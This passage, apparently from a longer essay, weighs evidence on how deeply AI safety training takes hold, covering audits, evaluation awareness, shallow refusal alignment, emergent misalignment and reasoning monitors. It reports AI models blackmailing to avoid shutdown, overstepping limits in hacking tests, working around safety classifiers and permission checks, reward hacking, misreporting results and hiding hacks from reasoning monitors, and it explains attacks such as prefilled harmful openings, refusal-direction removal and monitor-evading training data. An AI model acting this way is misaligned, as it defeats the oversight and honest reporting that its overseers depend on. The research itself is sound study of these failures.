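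Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, described how post-training corrected one harmful behavior in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In early 2025, most models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down, a type of behavior in AI agents that researchers call "agentic misalignment". Leike's colleague Jon Kutasov did most of the work on the fix, which consisted of new data for each stage of post-training: demonstrations, prompts for reinforcement learning, and artificial examples for the reward model. Leike wrote that agentic misalignment was "essentially 0" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward.

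That result is hard to explain without a real change in the model. But if the new data resembled the tests, the model may have learned how to behave in stories about shutdown without becoming much less willing to harm people elsewhere. Later events give this worry some support. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in 2026, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

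### Auditor, target and judge

People can't read enough conversations to find rare faults, so companies use other models to search for them. Leike considers these automated audits "very imperfect" but the best available measure of alignment.

In an audit, an AI model called the auditor receives a scenario and tries to get the model under test, the target, to misbehave. Leike's examples of scenarios include a shopping assistant for the dark web and an assistant that faces imminent shutdown unless it harms people. The auditor can adapt to what the target does, much as Roose rephrased his question when Bing's filter deleted an answer. A separate model, the judge, then scores the transcript.

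Anthropic's judge scores faults from 1 to 10, with lower scores being better. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, part of an online guide to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, gives Mythos Preview's average scores as about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour, 1.05 for cooperation with misuse and 1.03 for compliance with deception.

Very different models can have the same seemingly excellent average of 1.4. A model with frequent small lapses could get it by scoring 2 in 40 per cent of transcripts and 1 in the rest, as could a model that occasionally behaves appallingly, scoring 9 in 5 per cent of transcripts and 1 in the rest. Anyone worried about a repeat of Sydney would want to know which kind of model the company had built.

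Audit scores are also a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter failures, because auditors deliberately look for failures and most users don't. They are better suited to comparing two models under the same pressure. For that purpose they are better than a count of scandals, which can fall simply because fewer people are trying to provoke the chatbot.

Audits can also test a model without its filters. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable, the version for general use, adds filters for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic reports the audit results for Mythos 5.1, which it treats as the version without safeguards. A good result must therefore come from the model itself, whether training changed its general disposition or only its behaviour in scenarios like the auditor's.

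### A large fall, then smaller movements

By early 2025, companies were using much more reinforcement learning, and several of the resulting models worried Leike. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited loopholes in the tests that checked its code. OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and its o3 "lies a lot". Grok 4 called itself MechaHitler. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates, but Anthropic removed most of this behavior before release. Leike wrote an internal memo about the trend, which he later said "didn't age well".

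The audit results improved sharply over the following six months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, misbehaved much less than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, misbehaved even less. Leike added that users' impressions and simpler tests with fixed questions showed the same trend.

He also judged OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be on a par with Opus 4.5 and said that Google's models had improved. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is more informative than another good score for Claude would have been, because Anthropic uses its audit to decide what to fix in its own models, which might partly explain why they do well on it. OpenAI presumably had less chance to prepare for Anthropic's test, though it may have trained against similar scenarios of its own.

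In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview brought another large improvement. According to *Overview*, from the same online guide, Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.8 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for a model two generations older, and its resistance to misuse more than doubled.

After that, results did not improve with every release. Mythos 5 was roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview, and ahead of all other earlier Claude models, according to *claude fable 5*, an online copy of its system card. Anthropic reported in Opus 5's system card that the model was its best yet on the audit. Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, was slightly worse overall than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

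Mythos 5.1 declined slightly overall, though some of its behaviour improved. It cooperated with misuse a little more readily than Opus 5 and was quicker to believe users who claimed authorisation without proof. It also gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt asked it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often than its predecessors if the lie seemed fairly harmless. But it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits, invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task.

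Anthropic used system prompts as well as training to correct these problems. Instructions in the system prompt of its own chat service improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. Mythos 5 had also become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic dealt with most of this through the system prompt while it worked on a training fix for later models. In both cases, users of the chat service would have seen better behaviour even though the underlying model had not improved.

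Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophe, from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cited earlier as thezvi, tentatively agreed with the "low" rating for the next model, Mythos 5.2.

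A company can report better audit scores than a year earlier and also a higher risk without contradicting itself. More capable models can do more damage when they misbehave, and the incidents involved conduct that the company had not expected from its tests. Still, the higher risk rating is a reason not to treat the audit as a complete measure of disposition.

### Failures that people feared and have not seen

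Another argument for better dispositions concerns what models don't do. In his essay, Greenblatt argued that current models often oversell their work and play down its problems. A researcher at an AI lab replied that this was true and important, but that current models also lack several kinds of misalignment that had once seemed plausible at their level of ability:

- They do not "training-game", which means working out how the training process gives rewards and acting to collect them, even in unfamiliar settings.
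- They do not persistently pursue malign goals, such as gaining power, across many situations.
- They do not scheme, which means strategically undermining their training, their tests or other oversight.
- They do not take strategic steps to cover up their mistakes, and they generally admit to them when someone asks.
- They do not generally try to influence the world beyond the task in front of them, for example by steering money toward causes they favour.

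Greenblatt agreed about malign goals, scheming and outside influence. He was less sure about training-gaming, because some OpenAI models had reasoned quite hard about how a grader would judge them. He mostly accepted the claim about mistakes but noted that an earlier version of Mythos Preview had tried to cover some up. Another commenter cited an example from the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Mythos Preview never started one part of a job and made up technical details when the user asked why it was taking so long.

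The lab researcher also complained that people treat failures such as Sydney as bad news about alignment but seldom treat the absence of similar failures as good news. The complaint is sound as a matter of probability, because if seeing a failure should make someone more pessimistic, not seeing it should make them at least a little more optimistic.

How much each person's view changed depends on how strongly they had expected the failure. Greenblatt thought he would have given a model as capable as Mythos only about a 2 per cent chance of being a schemer, so he learned little when it turned out not to be one. The lab researcher had expected more trouble, and would once have put the chance of coherent training-gaming at perhaps 15 per cent for Agent-2, a fictional AI in the forecast *AI 2027*. The researcher now puts it at about 5 per cent.

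Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that alignment is hard, and that schemers could have appeared by now only if it is. If they gave hard alignment a 2 per cent chance of producing schemers this early, seeing none should lower their estimate that alignment is hard to about 49.5 per cent. If they gave it a 30 per cent chance, their estimate should fall to about 41 per cent. People who predicted disaster early therefore have more reason to change their minds than people who expected it only from much more capable models.

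Hubinger thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose the values that Claude 3 Opus would hold after ideal reflection over those of an average person. But he expects alignment to become much harder, for reasons that have barely been tested on current models.

People can still usually tell from a transcript whether a model behaved badly, and the company can then train the fault away. This will stop working if models begin to act in ways that people can't follow.

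The misaligned characters seen so far were also easy to catch. They stated their bad intentions in their reasoning, and testers could elicit these characters with invented scenarios. Hubinger suspects that the more theatrical misconduct, such as blackmail, comes from fiction about AI. A more capable model might instead imitate what it expects a real superintelligent AI to do, and might hide its intentions better.

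Hubinger still worries most about training models on long tasks, such as running a business for months or years, which companies have barely begun to do. This training would reward a model for gathering resources and influence. If the model developed lasting goals of its own, it would have a reason to behave well during training to protect those goals from change. Further training based only on results would then do little to correct them. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this route to catastrophe a 20 to 25 per cent chance, the highest of the three he considered.

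Leike is more optimistic, but he too describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. Garriga-Alonso, who is even more optimistic, left his safety job in December 2025 because he expected current methods to be enough. He argued that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. The three disagree much more about future systems than about present ones.

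Hubinger's distinction also helps explain why scandals like Sydney's would be among the first failures to disappear. Anyone can recognise a declaration of love to a married stranger as bad behaviour, so raters can mark it down, auditors can search for it and judges can score it. Removing it is real progress, but on the part of alignment that Hubinger considers easy.

### Companies that grade their own models

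Most of these results come from companies that sell the models they are testing. Greenblatt suspects that commercial incentives and motivated reasoning make system cards too favourable. He also objects that developers, even honest ones, keep adjusting their training until the available measures improve, and the model may improve much less in situations those measures don't cover.

Greenblatt also doubts that scores from successive models are comparable. In his experience, models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of what they can do, and that limit rises with each release. Newer models may therefore look better behaved on a fixed set of tasks simply because the tasks are easier for them. One test that stayed difficult gives his argument some support. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview impossible tasks and clearly told it not to reward hack, the model still reward hacked about 20 per cent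 of the time, much like earlier models. Greenblatt assumes that the company had been trying to lower this figure.

The judge could also bias the results, since a Claude model may grade other Claude models. Anthropic tested for favouritism by telling models that Claude had written a transcript and checking whether the score went up. *Section 4b*, also from the online guide, reports a difference of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and clearer favouritism in the older Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also found that the trends in its audit scores stayed the same when it changed the investigator model.

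A bias of 0.2 points could not explain a fall in destructive actions from 25 per cent to 0.8 per cent, though it might matter when two models have nearly equal scores. But a judge trained on the same principles as the target may overlook the same faults, regardless of who the transcript is attributed to, and the test does not check for this.

Records of real work avoid some of these difficulties because the tasks weren't designed as tests. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with permission checks switched off. These behaviours together appeared in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursuing a goal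 of its own.

That is encouraging, but a rate just under 0.01 per cent would still mean almost 100 cases per million outputs. The figure also covers only the cases that monitoring caught. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Outsiders have checked parts of the evidence, usually with limited access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before its release, but METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to carry out AI research, not its disposition. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's case on misalignment, but they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could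 have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how open and verifiable the documents were, so it doesn't show how well the models behaved.

Some outsiders have tested the models directly. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 use a security flaw to read files outside its test environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Anthropic also investigated serious misconduct during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute. Such tests can reveal faults that a company may miss, but a few incidents can't show whether the average model is better than it was in 2025.

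### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a problem even for an honest and independent tester, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Models can recognise some tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers.

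The simplest way to measure whether a model is aware of being tested is to count how often it mentions a test in its reply or written reasoning. The count can be too low, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, or too high, because it may mention one out of habit. Measured awareness rose by about 30 per cent from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but *Automated Behavioral Audit* attributes this more to the wording of the model's refusals than to any change in its reasoning.

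Researchers therefore also examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to recognisable ideas, such as the idea that a situation is artificial. In Anthropic's procedure, an investigator examines each audit transcript using tools that read these patterns, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activations link the idea of a test to a specific choice the model made.

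cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collected the results. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

These figures measure how common awareness is, but cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates its effect on behaviour. In a hypothetical audit, the model misbehaves in 2 per cent of transcripts, awareness shapes its choices in 43 per cent, and all the misbehaviour occurs in the other 57 per cent. If awareness made no difference, the true rate of misbehaviour would be 2 per cent. If the model would otherwise have misbehaved equally often in both groups, the true rate would be about 3.5 per cent. If awareness had prevented misbehaviour in every transcript where it played a part, the true rate would be 45 per cent.

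The last case is very unlikely, but the published percentages don't rule it out. Researchers could narrow the range by suppressing the activation pattern associated with test awareness and rerunning the audit. If misbehaviour hardly increased, they would have more reason to trust the original scores.

The best evidence against the objection that earlier models scored well mainly because they recognised the audit comes from the development of Opus 4.5. Anthropic found a dataset that was causing a lot of evaluation awareness and removed it. According to Leike, the final model was much less aware of tests and also much less misaligned. If the objection were right, reducing awareness should have made the scores worse. Leike also used evidence from inside the models to estimate the effect of awareness, and concluded that it was small compared with the progress Anthropic had made.

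This is good evidence about the improvement in 2025, though the finished model may have differed from earlier versions in other ways. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because Leike was writing in January, before the increases that cheema describes. He also said he couldn't speak for other companies' models.

Newer Claude models behaved better in the kind of test that the UK AI Security Institute had earlier run with Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' greater awareness that they were being tested.

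An outside experiment on Fable 5.2 suggests that awareness can now make a large difference. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often models cheated on a task by taking a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the sentence | Cheating rate with the sentence |
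|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

When the prompt included the sentence telling the model it was being tested, cheating fell by 87 per cent from one version to the next. Without that sentence, cheating fell by 40 per cent. The smaller improvement may be real, although Fable 5.2 could also have suspected a test in some runs without being told.

The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It used a single task and one change to the prompt, the added sentence, which peralice had picked from an earlier post as the most telling change. On a wider set of similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. At first peralice thought Anthropic might have solved this kind of cheating and the few remaining cases were grading errors. A closer look showed that Fable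 5.2 had described its solutions falsely, giving numbers that differed from those in its code.

peralice also tried a programming task from a public benchmark that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap. Fable 5.2 cheated on that one too. Overall, it seemed to lie, overstate its results and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

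## How deep the training goes

Audits record what a trained model does in the situations auditors thought to test. Researchers can also study what training changed by comparing the finished model with the text predictor it started as. If post-training gave the model a better disposition, the two should differ throughout their replies and across many kinds of situations, but if it changed only surface behavior, they may differ mainly in how their replies begin.

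### The first few words of a refusal

Some companies let anyone download their models, often including both the base model, from before post-training, and the trained version. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the two versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and of Google's Gemma-7B, both small models with about seven billion parameters. The paper uses the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply (the words and pieces of words that a model writes one at a time) and leaves the rest close to what the base model would write.

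The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. For a request x and the part of the reply before token t, it is

D_KL(π_trained(· | x, y_before t) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_before t)) = Σ π_trained(v) × ln(π_trained(v) / π_base(v))

Here π_trained(v) and π_base(v) are the probabilities that the two models give to v as the next token, and the sum runs over every possible token. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

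Suppose the trained model opens with a refusal 96 per cent of the time and the base model 10 per cent of the time. Counting only two options, refusing and not refusing, the divergence at the first token is about 2.0. If the trained model later gives some word a probability of 70 per cent and the base model gives it 65 per cent, the divergence there is only about 0.006.

Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests and had a version of GPT-3.5 without working safeguards answer each one. They then ran the base and safety-trained versions of Llama and Gemma through these answers and measured how much each pair's predictions diverged at every token. For both pairs, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later on. The trained Llama's refusals opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time, and the trained Gemma's opened with "I am unable" 96.7 per cent of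 the time.

Divergence could be low later in the answer simply because the text is easier to predict there. Once a sentence is under way, its grammar and topic determine most of the next words, so any two competent models will make largely similar predictions. The behavioural tests in the same paper are therefore more convincing than the low divergence.

In one test, the researchers began the replies of base models, which had received no safety training, with a refusal. Without this opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When its reply started with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 per cent. For Gemma it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. With those five words, the base models looked almost as safe as models that had received safety training.

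The opposite test began the trained models' replies with the opening of a harmful answer. The trained Llama model almost never gave harmful answers to direct requests, but it gave them 42.1 per cent of the time when the opening was five tokens long and 57.0 per cent when it was 40. The rate levelled off there, and the model still gave no harmful answer in more than four cases in ten, so most of the protection, but not all of it, was in the first few tokens.

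### Why training stops early

The probability of a whole reply is a product:

probability of harmful reply = probability of its first token × probability of the rest, given the first token

Training can make a harmful reply very unlikely by reducing only the chance of its first token. If that chance falls from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while the chance that the rest of the reply follows stays at 90 per cent, the chance of the whole reply drops from 45 per cent to 0.09 per cent. But if someone supplies the first token for the model, the chance is 90 per cent.

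Ordinary training data includes few examples of a reply that recovers from a harmful opening. People who write demonstrations don't naturally start giving dangerous instructions and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap, because it scores only the replies the model writes itself. Once the model opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it gets almost no feedback on recovering from a harmful opening.

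In theory, reinforcement learning could go deeper. The ideal result described earlier, in which new probabilities are proportional to old ones times e^(r/β), applies to whole replies, including those that start badly and recover. Suppose β is 1, harmful replies score four points lower than recoveries, and the model recovered from a bad opening 1 per cent of the time before training. Ideal training would raise that to about 36 per cent. Real training can fall well short of this if bad openings rarely occur.

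Qi and colleagues tried to fill the gap with 256 training examples built from harmful requests. About half the time an example was used, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to a refusal. The researchers trained the Llama model further on these examples, mixed with harmless requests to preserve its usual answers. The table shows the share of harmful replies under four kinds of attack.

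| Attack | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply begun with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply begun with 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Machine-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual settings for choosing tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The new version also diverged more from the base model at later tokens, and its ordinary answers were almost as good as the original's. Judges preferred its answers to an older OpenAI model's 49.5 per cent of the time, against 51.8 per cent for the original. The deeper training helped most against the attack that most resembled the new examples. Optimised requests still worked about half as often as before, so the training carried over only partly to them.

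### A judgement of harm deep in the reply

The improvement also weakened in longer replies. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started replies with dozens to thousands of tokens of harmful text. After 500 tokens, the ordinary version of Gemma-2-9B refused to continue in at most 1.3 per cent of cases. A version with deeper training refused in 47 to 61 per cent, depending on the set of requests.

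Nearly all the models in these experiments were open, from families such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. The exception, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, refused less than 25 per cent of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text, so a flagship model in 2025 could have the same weakness as small open models. But Sonnet 4 came out before the large improvement in Anthropic's audits late that year, so the result may not apply to its successors.

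Zhang and colleagues then found a way to bring the refusals back without changing the model's parameters. Chat software puts a marker before each of the assistant's turns, and the researchers inserted this marker again in the middle of a harmful reply, as if a new turn were starting. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95 per cent of the time, even 500 tokens into the reply.

They also applied a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, to the open models. The probe distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with more than 99.5 per cent accuracy at the reinserted marker, but did much worse at the last token the model had written. When the researchers used the probe to stop harmful replies, it caught nearly all of them at every depth they tried, up to 2,500 tokens, even for DeepSeek models that often failed to refuse when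 the marker appeared.

The probe alone is weak evidence of a good disposition. Any model that understands text well is likely to represent internally that a text explains how to poison a neighbour, and a probe can detect information that has no effect on the reply. The refusals after the marker are better evidence because the model produced them itself. They suggest that safety training gave these models a real tendency to refuse, but that it operates mainly at the start of a turn.

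The same probe also makes it harder to distinguish better models from better filters. It reads a model's own activations, but a company that used it to cut off bad replies would be running a filter.

### Conversations that drift

Attackers who can't write the start of the reply can still spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Across five collections of such conversations, Llama gave safe replies 59.9 per cent of the time on average, and Qwen 46.1 per cent. On conversations written by human testers, the figures were 38.0 and 22.3 per cent.

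The paper attributes this to shallow alignment. By the final message, a helpful opening is the most natural way to continue, so the model never starts to refuse. Sydney's drift in long sessions may have had a similar cause, although Roose was not trying to extract dangerous instructions. Both cases suggest that a chatbot's good behaviour early in a conversation is a poor guide to how it will behave later.

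As a remedy, Ma and colleagues had the model write a short assessment of the user's intentions, then a decision to comply or refuse, before replying. Reinforcement learning rewarded either correct decisions or safe replies, depending on the version. The average rate of safe replies rose to between 88 and 93 per cent. On the human testers' conversations it reached 59 to 75 per cent, which was a large gain, but many replies were still unsafe.

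They also measured the KL divergence between the model before and after this training, with both versions writing assessments. The divergence was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. Training had still mainly changed an early part of the output, but that part now included an explicit decision. When the researchers removed the decision and kept the assessment, the model was less safe than the original Llama model on the human testers' conversations.

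The training also made both models refuse more harmless requests. On one test, Llama's rate of needless refusals rose from 10 per cent to more than 20, and on another from 30 per cent to 50 or more. A company that accepted those rates would probably have fewer scandals, partly because its assistant would answer fewer requests.

### A single direction for refusal

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, a single direction controlled whether the model refused requests. A direction is a particular combination of changes to the numbers in a model's activations. Removing it stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests but barely changed most of their other abilities. The researchers could also make the models refuse harmless requests by adding it.

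Safety training may have added more than a switch, because a single point of control can depend on a great deal of processing. Much of the network may help recognise a harmful request, with the result then affecting the reply through one direction. Removing that direction would stop the recognition from affecting the reply but leave the recognition itself intact. The DeepSeek results are consistent with this, since a probe could detect harm even when the model went on writing.

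Refusal is also only one part of a model's conduct. Sydney's declarations of love weren't responses to a request it should have refused. A model without its refusal direction might still be polite and truthful, and might not declare love to users. The finding therefore matters most for misuse, and mainly for open models, because users of an ordinary chat service can't edit the model's activations.

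### What further training undoes

Companies and outside developers often train a finished model further for a new purpose. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model further on 100 examples of harmful requests with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent after six updates to its parameters.

The ease with which good behaviour can be reversed may only show that training is powerful. Bad behaviour can disappear just as quickly. After one model had learned broad misconduct from insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misconduct completely. If easy reversal proved that good behaviour was superficial, it would prove the same about bad behaviour.

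In a more discriminating experiment, Qi and colleagues repeated the further training with a strong penalty for changing the probabilities of the reply's first five tokens and a much weaker one for later tokens. They also tried harmless training material. The table shows the share of harmful replies afterwards. Before this training, the share was 1.5 per cent for Llama and 1.8 per cent for Gemma.

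| Further training on | Llama | Llama, opening protected | Gemma | Gemma, opening protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Summaries of chats | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Protecting the first five tokens prevented nearly all the damage, which is much better evidence that the training is shallow than the damage itself. It isn't conclusive, because a reply that opens with a refusal seldom turns harmful later, so the test could have missed changes in how the protected models handle later tokens.

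The harmless material is more relevant to dispositions, because good behaviour that is part of a model's disposition should survive training for an unrelated purpose. Llama's good behaviour deteriorated badly after it was trained to summarise chats, while Gemma's survived. The two models were about the same size, and both differed from their base models mainly at the start of a reply, so this kind of shallowness evidently doesn't determine how well a model's safety will survive further training.

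### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can introduce harmful behaviour as well as remove refusals. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour, caused by further training, on subjects outside that training. The model's conduct must also have really changed, since a damaged model can give bad answers simply because it is incompetent.

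Researchers have produced emergent misalignment in several model families and sizes, not only in small open models, using incorrect advice, harmful text and reinforcement learning. How often it appears depends on the data, the model and the training method. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* shows that models with the same score on the usual test can misbehave in different ways, so a single percentage is a poor measure of how training has changed a model.

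A plausible explanation is that the training can strengthen a malicious character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. Sabotaged code could come from an assistant with one narrow habit or from a malicious character. Training on such code can strengthen either, and the malicious character has many other bad habits. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reviews evidence for this account. Researchers have found "misaligned persona" features in models' activations that predict the misconduct and can cause it. Soligo and colleagues found that different kinds of bad training produced much the same internal pattern. They argue that general misalignment is a more stable solution than misconduct confined to one task and fits the training data better.

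The effect doesn't always appear. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a model that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit flawed tests in many ways. It sometimes found new tricks in new environments but showed little other misconduct. Its developers concluded that it had learned strategies for particular contexts and a slight drive to use them, rather than a bad character. This supports Greenblatt's impression that models often learn something narrower than people fear.

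Emergent misalignment gives some support to both sides of the argument about dispositions. If a few bad examples can make a model worse in general, its good behavior was not firmly fixed. But the same effect shows that training can change much more than the opening of a reply, including how a model behaves in situations it wasn't trained for. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, suggested in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that narrow good training might spread in a similar way, producing "emergent alignment".

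Fixes for emergent misalignment can be less complete than they look. Developers can mix good examples into the bad data, train the model afterwards on helpful and honest replies, or add instructions during training that present the bad behaviour as something the user requested. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026*, a digest of research, reports that all three methods suppress the misalignment on the usual test. The misconduct returns when a prompt resembles the original bad training, so a company that ran only the usual test would wrongly conclude that it had fixed the model.

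Companies also try to prevent such damage by screening training data for harmful content. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues tested this defence at Anthropic. They told a Claude model to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to the company's own but still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

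The experiment was deliberately one-sided. Anthropic has other defences, and a monitor is less likely to miss data that nobody has optimised against it. Still, the experiment shows that data a monitor judges harmless can teach misconduct. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) makes a related claim about data that itself shows good behaviour.

### A penalty that hid the fault

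The clearest case of training that concealed a fault comes from Google. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that in one training run, a penalty for reward hacks, or shortcuts that exploit the grading, was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the results. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released.

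Over the course of training, the model used terms connected with hacking 61 per cent less often, while the share of reward hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26 per cent more common. The 61 and 26 per cent figures are relative changes.

If that last figure is a fair guide to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start of training had become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

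The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the hack or by leaving it out of its reasoning, but only leaving it out kept the reward for a high score. The odds that a hack went unmentioned rose by a factor of about 4.5. In the ideal formula for reinforcement learning, with β at 1, a penalty of 1.5 points on openly discussed hacks would be enough to produce that change. The penalty is the likely cause, because in a comparable run where the graders could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

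Google cited the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, from the same series of research digests, describes "feedback spillover", in which training on the final answers alone also makes the reasoning less revealing. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, noted that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody had noticed this when the model came out, because the relevant test did not yet exist.

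Penalties hide some faults but can largely fix others. When Sydney told Roose that he didn't love his wife, the misconduct was the statement itself, so training that made such statements rare would have removed most of the problem. In reward hacking, a model's words only reveal misconduct that takes place elsewhere, so the model can stop using those words and continue to reward hack.

### Attack, retraining and ordinary use

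Descriptions of safety training as fragile often combine three claims that need separate evidence. One is that models are fragile under attack: people who set out to make them misbehave often succeed. The experiments with harmful openings and drifting conversations support this for small open models, and one of them also supports it for Claude Sonnet 4. Many of the attacks need more control than a chat website gives its users, but long, misleading conversations don't, so they are the most likely of these attacks to produce a screenshot of a chatbot misbehaving. Government tests of commercial safeguards usually cover the model and its filters together, so they can't show how much of the resistance to attack comes from training.

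Further training can also undo a model's good behavior. Users of a flagship assistant can't retrain it, so this weakness matters mostly for open models that others adapt and for companies updating their own models. The evidence is mixed, as the contrast between Llama and Gemma shows, and developers don't always check for the problem. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026, describes AI agents that devised training to correct ten kinds of misconduct, but Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

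A model could have both weaknesses and still be reliable in ordinary use, when nobody is attacking or retraining it. The trained Llama model gave harmful answers to 1.5 per cent of direct harmful requests, 57 per cent after a harmful opening and 88.9 per cent after harmful training. Even the lowest figure comes from harmful requests, which most people never make.

A model could also resist attacks and still be unreliable in ways that tests of its resistance don't cover. Evans described an example to Qureshi. When people asked Claude how likely the AI investment boom was to collapse, it gave lower estimates to those who mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic. Mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect. The researchers could find the bias by comparing answers to different versions of the question, but an ordinary user would see only one estimate and have no reason to take a screenshot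 of it.

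## Filters, instructions and release decisions around the model

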